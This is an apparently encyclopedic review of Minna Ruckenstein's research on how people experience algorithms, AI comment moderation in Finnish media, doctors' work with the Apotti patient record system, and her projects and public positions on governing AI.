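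Ruckenstein nevertheless takes such stories seriously as part of what she calls algorithmic folklore, the stories and theories people exchange about what algorithms do, whether or not they are accurate. She starts from the fact that companies conceal how their most influential systems work, partly to stop people from gaming them. Even specialists in cybersecurity and digital marketing have only partial information. Maisa therefore cannot look up the answer and has to piece one together from a post, a phone call and a general awareness that companies collect data. Her suspicion shows what she thinks companies are capable of, and that she cannot find out whether she is right.

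Many of Ruckenstein's interviewees believed that Facebook listens to conversations through their phones, and they cited advertisements for things they had just been talking about. There is no evidence that it does. Ruckenstein calls the belief an "affective fact", one that feels true without evidence and grows stronger when someone denies it, since people would expect Facebook to deny it. Other stories involve different companies and devices, but the people telling them reason as Maisa does, treating a striking coincidence as evidence about a system they cannot inspect. From comparing these stories, Ruckenstein concludes that people learn about algorithms largely by noticing their own reactions to them and telling others.

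This account of how people form beliefs is persuasive, but it does not show how many people hold them. The publisher promises "a more generalizable story" in its description, as reproduced by the bookseller Abbey's. The way of reasoning may well generalize to any setting where systems are secret and their results are visible, which researchers could check in other countries. Measuring how common it is, even in Finland, would require surveys. Interviews are especially unsuited to this, because an interviewer who asks about experiences with algorithms will hear the memorable ones.

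The stories also don't establish what a system does, although some come closer than others. Savolainen studied Reddit discussions about shadow banning, the suspected practice of secretly reducing the visibility of someone's posts. Platforms deny doing this, but they are known to have policies for quietly suppressing "borderline" content. She cites a survey in which as many as a third of American social media users believed it had happened to them. Savolainen acknowledges that forum discussions cannot reveal what proportion of posts platforms suppress.

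Vehkoo describes a rumour, which began in May 2021, that the Finnish tabloid *Iltalehti* was deleting readers' comments in support of Prime Minister Sanna Marin and keeping those that favoured the right-wing populist Finns Party. The newspaper had outsourced moderation to Utopia Analytics, whose founder and chairman was a Finns Party member of parliament. The editor, Perttu Kauppinen, replied that human moderators made some of the decisions. Many complainants got to see whether a person or the software had removed their comments, and the mistakes were typically human. The newspaper's own inquiry found no evidence that the company had adjusted its system to favour the party. The rumour thus seems to have been wrong about the software, and opening the records did more to settle the matter than interviews could have. Still, the rumour drew attention to a reasonable concern about a politician's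 company helping to decide which political comments appear.

Folklore shows that people feel watched, but inaccurate stories can also lead them to take precautions against the wrong things. Ruckenstein observed that people who suspect their phones of listening rarely suspect Facebook's like button, although Facebook can use the button to track their visits to other websites even if they never click on it.

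### Pleasure, fear and irritation

Ruckenstein organises the stories around the "structure of feeling", the Welsh literary and cultural critic Raymond Williams's term for a shared way of experiencing a period that has not yet settled into stated opinions. The term suits interviewees who agree that something is wrong but cannot say what. Ruckenstein adapts it by describing three coexisting structures of pleasure, fear and irritation, and a person can move between them in a single conversation. She treats these feelings as cultural patterns because they recur among people who live under the same conditions. Categories this broad could fit almost any reaction to any technology, so their value depends on what each helps to explain.

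Pleasure helps explain why people put up with tracking. According to Ruckenstein, the most common reactions are about convenience, about things "just feeling good or right" when the banking is done and dinner arrives at the door. One of her interviewees, Frank, is a growth hacker, a marketer who looks for quick ways to win customers online. He would happily let Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, learn his habits and order the detergent, and he believes that the more he reveals, the better the service will be. Ruckenstein thinks it explains too little to say that companies have fooled him, as critics of the data economy might, because that leaves out what he gets from the arrangement. But Frank earns his living from digital marketing, so his enthusiasm is weak evidence of how other people feel.

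Ruckenstein's account of fear draws on the geographer Hille Koskela, who studied women's fear in Finnish cities in the 1990s. Women avoided certain places, especially at night, so they could use less of the city than men, even though violence against women happens more often at home than in parks and alleys. The "digital geography of fear" applies this idea to life online. Some people keep their opinions to themselves for fear of harassment they have never experienced. Others worry that their ageing parents will click on a link and fall for a scam. Co-liberative Computing, an unsigned chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, adds that people protect themselves with ad blockers and fake accounts, which makes them feel safer but doesn't solve the larger problem. Younger Finns use the verb *kuumottaa*, roughly "to heat up", for an uneasy awareness that digital life is going in a bad direction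 and that they can do little about it.

The comparison shows that fear can restrict people's lives whether or not the danger is great, but it is less useful for judging how great the danger is. A researcher can use crime statistics to show that women fear parks more than the figures warrant and homes less. Hardly any comparable figures exist for covert tracking, and Ruckenstein accepts that some of these fears may be impossible to verify. So a researcher often cannot tell whether a given digital fear is too strong, like the fear of parks, or too weak, like the fear of homes.

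Ruckenstein is most interested in people's irritation with algorithms. A listener with refined tastes complains that Spotify keeps recommending Ed Sheeran. A single search brings weeks of irrelevant advertisements, and people tire of correcting the system, which the book calls algorithm fatigue. These are examples of friction, which occurs when a system doesn't fit the life of the person using it. People have little reason to think about how a company classifies them while its recommendations suit them. When a service that is supposed to know them treats them as a typical woman of thirty, they notice the category and can say what is wrong with it. According to Petit Fours' *On imagination, (ir)relevance, and friction* (2025), Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi have since used friction as a research method to study data work in Finnish prisons.

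Irritation is more informative than fear, since the annoyed person usually has a specific mistake in mind. But irritation alone is not enough to decide what to do about the mistake. Some of the people in the book want companies to collect less data, while others want to benefit more from the data collected about them. A company could respond to the second group by tracking everyone more closely.

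### Care for algorithmic futures

In the last full chapter, Ruckenstein contrasts two ways of assigning responsibility. Under a "logic of choice", individuals are expected to learn the necessary skills, decide which services to use and take the blame if things go badly. She objects that much of this choice is nominal because people can hardly avoid digital systems. Under a "logic of care", responsibility is shared. Designers would take account of differences between people, let users correct mistakes, leave room for human judgement and use complaints to learn what needs to change. People would also have "breathing space" to reflect and resist pressure.

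Ruckenstein makes the same argument to her students. In her course on emotions and technologies in consumer society, they think up ways to manage their own social media use, and she asks them, "what if it's not you?" She thinks it is both too much and unfair to expect people, especially children, to regulate themselves in an environment built to keep them there, because self-control is easier for those who have other things in their lives to turn to. Netflix once announced on Twitter that it was competing with sleep, and Ruckenstein wants a public debate about whether that is acceptable.

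The case against relying on individual willpower is strong, and it does not depend on how many people feel frightened or annoyed. The positive proposal is less clear. Ruckenstein's team found that users often wish algorithms were more human and could understand them at exactly the right moment. A system that did this would need a great deal of information about them, which would leave less of the breathing space Ruckenstein also asks for. The principle of care does not settle whether understanding or breathing space should take priority, or who should decide.

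### Reviews

The publisher, University of California Press, prints praise from Helen Kennedy and Dawn Nafus, two scholars of everyday data. Nafus finds "the seeds of collective change" in these seemingly psychological responses. Endorsements on a publisher's page are meant to sell the book, so the reviews are a better guide. *Journalism & Mass Communication Quarterly* published a three-page *Book Review* (2026) online on 26 January 2026, more than two and a half years after the book appeared, and included it in its June issue.

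The communication scholar Katalin Feher reviewed the book earlier, in *Minna Ruckenstein, The Feel of Algorithms* (Feher, 2024). She liked its readable style and found its passages on choice and care the most remarkable. These passages connect personal responsibility with the responsibility of people who plan technology. But she thought the book dwelt on a dystopian future and could use a more optimistic perspective, that Facebook dominated it more than was justified, and that it mostly reflected the views of a professional elite and experienced users.

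The book partly answers the first criticism. Frank is an optimist, and Ruckenstein gives a whole chapter to convenience and enthusiasm. That chapter has 29 pages, compared with 35 for fear and 31 for friction, according to the contents list on De Gruyter's page for *Coevolving with Algorithms*. Since Ruckenstein regards pleasure as the most common reaction, Feher's point about emphasis is fair. But the book gives space to fear and irritation because its purpose is to find out what needs changing.

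Feher suggested that Facebook's prominence might reflect how much people used different platforms over the decade of research. Another explanation is that Granroth found her first interviewees through Facebook, so people who used it were bound to be well represented.

The charge of elitism is only partly fair to the 2017 interviews, whose participants ranged from people with only comprehensive schooling to one with a doctorate. Maisa, a practical nurse, hardly belongs to a professional elite either. But Granroth's interviewees were mostly in their late twenties and all in or around Helsinki, and the next group she approached worked in marketing. The book recommends paying attention to differences between people, so more interviews with those who find digital services hardest to use would have made it stronger. Ruckenstein mentions ageing parents who might click on the wrong link, but only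 through their children's worries about them.

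## Research inside organisations and proposals for governing AI

In 2018 Ruckenstein was studying the moderators who remove comments from online forums. Much of her later research was also with employees who have to make an algorithmic system work, and her proposals for governing AI draw heavily on what they told her.

### Moderators and the logic of care

The moderator study was part of a two-year project on the media business that received 114,600 euros from the Helsingin Sanomat Foundation. Ruckenstein, Turunen and colleagues report in *Unohda median murros* (2020) that they interviewed people about moderation work and, in April 2018, tested their findings on thirteen people who had done or worked with moderation at media houses and specialist firms in the Helsinki region. Pirjo Väyrynen, an expert on moderating online discussions, worked with them throughout. The team also followed two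 AI tools, one that Utopia Analytics supplied to Aller for the Suomi24 forum and one that the software company Vincit built for the public broadcaster Yle.

Utopia trained its model on the forum's record of what human moderators had removed. In 2020 the forum received about 315,000 comments a month. The model accepted or rejected them and passed borderline or unfamiliar ones to a human moderator, whose decisions became new training material. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi (2020), in *Automating Society Report 2020*, stress that such a model only repeats judgements people have already made about what belongs in a conversation. Soon after Suomi24 adopted it, messages began disappearing at random. Some users suspected an attack on free speech, and others blamed a malfunctioning AI. The more likely cause was bugs in the forum's own technical system. The Suomi24 team restored wrongly removed messages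 and gave users the kind of explanation Maisa never got from her insurer, describing how people and software divided the work.

Ruckenstein and Linda Turunen used the phrase "logic of care" in *Re-humanizing the platform*, the journal article from the study. Ruckenstein later applied the phrase to algorithms in general in *The Feel of Algorithms*. Moderators who follow this logic continually look after the whole culture of a discussion, as well as deleting illegal or abusive posts. To "re-humanize" a platform is to organise it around this kind of moderators' judgement. In their final report, the researchers wrote that machines that work well free people for other tasks, but those that work badly make people resemble algorithms.

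Yle announced in January 2020 that it was giving up AI moderation because only a human could make out the tone of a discussion, while Suomi24 called its tool indispensable for a service of its size. Moderators are well placed to describe what good moderation involves, but they also have an interest in showing that their jobs are necessary. Part of the technical argument is also out of date. A model trained on one forum's past removals had few relevant examples when a new kind of post appeared. A current language model can apply a written rule to such a post, though someone still has to write the rule and take responsibility for mistakes.

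In November 2019, the team invited three Finnish health associations to a workshop. All three had experienced what they saw as inconsistent censorship on social media, and written rules had not helped them. Facebook had removed the page of one, the Psoriasis Association, because it considered a picture of a woman diving too sexual. The researchers observed that platforms publish their moderation practices but do not explain the inconsistencies.

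In 2022 Ruckenstein edited the book *Everyday Automation* with Pink, Martin Berg and Deborah Lupton, the sociologist who had criticised self-tracking. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi's chapter is about prisoners who label data for AI, marking up examples for a model to learn from. Producing training data was the prisoners' job, whereas Suomi24's moderators produced it as a by-product of looking after a forum.

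### Values and breakages

Ruckenstein founded her research group, the Datafied Life Collaboratory, and has led three projects on algorithmic systems since 2022. The first, REIMAGINE ADM (ADM stands for automated decision-making), ran from October 2022 to September 2025. CHANSE, a joint programme of 27 research funders from 24 countries, funded it. ZRC SAZU's *Reimagining public values in algorithmic futures* lists Ruckenstein's Helsinki centre as the lead partner and two faculties of the University of Ljubljana among the other partners. The researchers wanted to see how people weigh values such as efficiency, solidarity and openness in actual cases, including insurance, energy and border control.

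Ruckenstein does not regard efficiency as bad in itself, but she wants people to examine what it does to other values. She gives two examples in the University of Helsinki's *Reimagining algorithmic futures*. Perle Møhl studied facial recognition at borders, which its promoters presented as efficient and tamperproof. She found it no more efficient than manual border control, and it clashed with privacy and solidarity. Her case suggests that people should also check whether the promised efficiency exists. In Sweden, Julia Velkova showed that data centres take up electricity grid capacity that other local industries need, so the centres' energy use becomes a question of fair access.

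Ruckenstein also helped present a deck of cards for such discussions. In *Vocabularies for algorithmic futures*, Lehtiniemi, Elhadj and colleagues explain that AI ethics tends to focus on abstract principles that few people would dispute and that give little practical guidance. Their cards contain questions about seven concepts, including thresholds, responsibility and friction.

REPAIR, the second project, began at the same time as REIMAGINE ADM and, according to Tampere University's *Valuable breakages*, also ended in September 2025. It brought together the University of Helsinki, Tampere University and LUT University, and the think tank Demos Helsinki coordinated the work with companies and other outside partners. The project started from the idea that people notice infrastructure when it fails, so researchers can learn from breakages how to renew a system in keeping with the values of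 a Nordic welfare state. The Research Council of Finland's *Valuable breakages* lists a grant of 965,478 euros to the lead party. That record covers only 2022 and 2023, and Ruckenstein later acknowledged a second grant number, so the total was probably larger.

### Doctors and Apotti

With REPAIR's funding, Ruckenstein (2025), in *The Darker Qualities of Repair*, studied what happened to doctors after hospitals and health stations in the Helsinki region adopted Apotti, a new patient data system. The company behind it, also called Apotti, belongs to the HUS hospital district, the City of Helsinki and several municipalities. In April 2016 it signed an agreement with Epic Systems, an American supplier of health record software, and committed to adapting Epic's packages to Finnish law, language and services. The system was supposed to be the world's first to integrate health care and social services.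 It would also gather data on how professionals worked, so that their actions could be traced and compared.

The planners set usability requirements for the purchase, and hundreds of professionals helped with the preparations. Yet after the system went live at Peijas Hospital in November 2018, doctors complained about complicated workflows, poor machine translation and patient information they could not find in time. Before Apotti, 44 per cent of physicians in the region agreed that information systems help improve the quality of care, but fewer than 10 per cent agreed in a 2021 survey that Ruckenstein cites. The company's managing director had said in October 2020 that the benefits might take years to appear.

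In March 2023, more than four years after the launch, Ruckenstein's project held four workshops to find out whether things had settled down. The Finnish Medical Society Duodecim helped recruit 25 doctors with two to 35 years' experience. Nearly all used Apotti every day, and most had done so for over a year. They worked in groups of three to five, writing concrete examples on sticky notes and discussing them with a facilitator.

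Research on repair often treats mending as a creative activity that people learn from, as Ruckenstein and her co-authors did in *Broken data*. The doctors instead described making repeated repairs that took time away from patients and left the system about as bad as before. Ruckenstein calls these the darker qualities of repair and distinguishes three forms.

The doctors make "corrective clicks" to try to piece together a scattered record. A doctor looking for a cardiologist's instructions has to open one small entry after another, and one of them may report that a nurse has changed a diaper. Another doctor described clicking through so many places that they forgot the original task. Some complained of sore wrists. The problem is partly that Epic developed its software for American insurance-based health care, and clicks designed for that system's documentation can be irrelevant in Finland.

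"Workflow fixes" are changes that doctors make to Apotti's set-up so they can get through the day. One doctor who also worked as Apotti support hid unneeded tabs, because the screen showed twenty and the unit used four. Doctors have to repeat this for each new colleague and hope that the next update does not undo it. Apotti works best for a person who stays at one personalised screen, but hospital doctors move between units and may want to look at a screen together with a nurse.

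"Cosmetic repair" leaves the underlying fault in place. One doctor compared it to scraping mould off a wall and painting over it. Doctors report problems to IT support in written requests called tickets, and a reply can take a year. One group had made a batch of proposals two years earlier, and only one had been implemented, just recently. As a result, Apotti now fills in the location code on death certificates, which is about fifteen digits long and had always been the same. Support staff often answered other requests by saying that the feature was Epic's and they could not change it.

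The three forms call for different remedies. Better-organised records would spare doctors many of the clicks, and settings that survived updates and followed doctors from unit to unit would save them much of the work of correcting them. Cosmetic repair is harder to fix because the people who receive the complaints have no right to alter the software, which is a matter for the contract.

Ruckenstein's evidence comes from volunteers, most of whom disliked Apotti before they arrived. Of the 24 whose questionnaires were not lost to a technical glitch, 18 were negative about it, five neutral and one positive. She tried to recruit doctors who had praised the system or helped to build it. Many promised to come but did not, and one later explained that people who liked Apotti were tired of being badgered about its shortcomings. After two workshops the researchers hypothesised that doctors could see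 less of a patient's situation than before. They put this to the next two groups, who agreed. This is a weak test, because the researchers had recruited these groups in the same way as the first two and told them the hypothesis before they answered.

The 2021 survey is better evidence that discontent was widespread, but it measured opinions about care, not care itself. Some doctors believed that Apotti had endangered patients, while another only strongly suspected it. Doctors also said that they now saw seven patients a day instead of nine, but they had no official figures. Appointment records and incident reports could help settle both questions. Ruckenstein does not claim to have assessed the whole system, and she allows that such reforms may suit managers and administrators better than physicians. The workshops show in detail what kinds of extra work a system like this can create, and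 a hospital could look for them before buying one. One participant was thinking of giving up a medical specialty for private general practice simply to get away from Apotti. If other doctors react the same way, the consequences for the public service could be considerable.

### Brokering

Ruckenstein's third project, BROKERS, aims to prevent such trouble while a system is still being developed. The Research Council of Finland's *Brokering algorithmic futures (BROKERS)* records a grant of 299,947 euros for 2025 and 2026. Brokering means connecting the people who must understand one another during development, such as engineers, lawyers and managers. The project set out to identify who needs to talk to whom, and to turn the answers into tools that fit organisations' existing routines.

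The first workshop, in August 2025, had twelve participants, five of them from the project team. The University of Helsinki's *Vocabulary for brokering* reports that participants described brokers as both insiders and outsiders, who notice what a group does not know and find ways to supply that knowledge. The team listed twelve brokering practices, including translating, matchmaking and caring. People who saw the list pointed out that it left out all unwelcome practices, such as disrupting or removing things. Participants also said that brokering is often extra work and that a broker may be the first to lose their job.

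The team then interviewed brokers, including Rachel Charlotte Smith, an anthropologist at Aarhus University who works on a digital twin, a computer model of a city district that planners can use to test energy policies. According to the University of Helsinki's *Brokering alternative AI futures*, she has seen model builders simulate areas they have never properly engaged with, and finds that conversations with data specialists drift towards whatever they can quantify. Her collaboration surveyed 1,300 residents about matters such as noise and access to green spaces, and the results are going into the model. She is also developing an alternative platform with residents. The team calls work on a project's concrete tasks "pipeline brokering" and work that questions its underlying assumptions "paradigm brokering". Smith uses pipeline brokering to create opportunities for paradigm brokering.

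BROKERS has reported interim results, a vocabulary and a worked example. According to its funding description, the project will also demonstrate that human perspectives improve algorithmic systems. The Aarhus example shows that a broker can change what goes into a model. Testing whether the model then leads to better decisions would require a comparison with projects that had no broker.

The project presented its case to a wider audience at an event in Helsinki on 18 September 2025, where Ruckenstein and Pink appeared with speakers from technology consultancies and the Finnish Digital Agency. *The Hidden Curators of AI* (2025), the University of Helsinki's announcement of the event, cited an MIT report that 95 per cent of generative AI pilots fail, and said that projects often fail because they try to replace people. But a pilot can also fail because nobody needed it or because the model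 is too weak. The figure alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right, and the pilots used models that newer ones have since overtaken.

### Public positions on AI

Ruckenstein has taken part in public discussion of AI. In 2019 she gave a presentation on the common good to the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future. She and Lehtiniemi wrote about Finland for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that examines automated decision-making. She also sits on GESDA's anticipation committee.

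In *Who is GenAI?*, an undated essay that is her most direct statement about generative AI, Ruckenstein writes that the technology "will do well because we humans make it do well". People learn how to phrase their requests, tell chatbots about their lives and adjust their work to what the software can do, while the software adapts to what they provide. She calls this co-evolution and compares it to social media, where people gradually learned what attracted likes and the platforms pushed that material in a more polarising direction. She wants people to notice the invisible work this involves, and the sadness of artists and scholars whose works become training data. She also wants people to question their AI companions when these threaten something they value, such as their time or profession.

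The essay is convincing about workplaces, where an AI tool may depend on staff who put up with its mistakes and correct them. It explains less fully why the technology improves. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that progress does not depend on patient users.

Ruckenstein also objects to "repetitive questioning of whether AI reigns or is a threat", because it treats AI as separate from the people around it. She is criticising how people frame the debate, and the essay does not estimate how dangerous AI might become or take a position on catastrophic risk.

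In the AlgorithmWatch chapter, Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi apply a similar view to public policy. They complain that Finnish debate about automated decisions repeatedly neglects the political, economic and organisational setting of the software. They also want company representatives to join the discussion, and think developers should not feel under attack.

### Contracts, competition and the law

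Even so, better collaboration may not change much, since a company's reasons for building a system and an authority's legal duties stay the same however well people talk to each other. Hundreds of professionals helped prepare Apotti, for example, and doctors trained to adapt the software acted as brokers between their colleagues and the IT specialists. Participants said changes still stalled because Epic controlled the software.

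The case of Digital Minds supports the same conclusion. This Finnish company offered to assess job applicants by analysing their private email with their consent. AlgorithmWatch publicised the service, and one of its writers reported it to the data protection ombudsperson, who suspected that it broke the law and questioned whether someone who needs a job can freely refuse. The company withdrew the service soon afterwards. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi concluded from such cases that companies must be part of the dialogue. Talking to the founders did help to establish the facts, including that only one applicant had ever agreed to the email analysis. But the order of events suggests that publicity and the threat of legal trouble did more than dialogue to end the service.

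Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi address legal duties as well as collaboration. They report that in November 2019 Finland's Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsperson found the Tax Administration's automated procedures unlawful. More than 80 per cent of tax decisions were fully automatic, and it was unclear which official was personally accountable for them. Closer cooperation between programmers and tax officials could not have supplied the missing legal basis. Finland has had general legislation on automated decisions in public administration since 2023.

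Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi also defend the law where it stops a project. Eksote, the social and health care district of South Karelia, had used records from clinics, schools and social services to identify 1,340 risk factors for problems in childhood, from bad teeth to siblings who bullied others. Its developers wanted a system that would raise an alarm about individual children. The law allowed them to combine unidentifiable data for research, but not to monitor identifiable children continuously. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi argue that such laws set boundaries for the use of data, and that systems for tracking individuals can breed distrust. REPAIR likewise planned to study how regulation could make algorithmic systems easier to repair.

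The answer on commercial incentives is less developed. In their report on the media project, Ruckenstein and colleagues admit that participants found it hard even to imagine alternatives to the dominant business models, let alone to break away from those models under competitive pressure. They argue that people have to turn general principles such as transparency into concrete rules for particular situations. Paradigm brokering could help if it began early enough, for instance by getting a hospital district to negotiate the right to change software before it signs a contract. The broker would need the authority to delay a purchase, which would be hard to get if the employer sees the role as the easiest one to cut.
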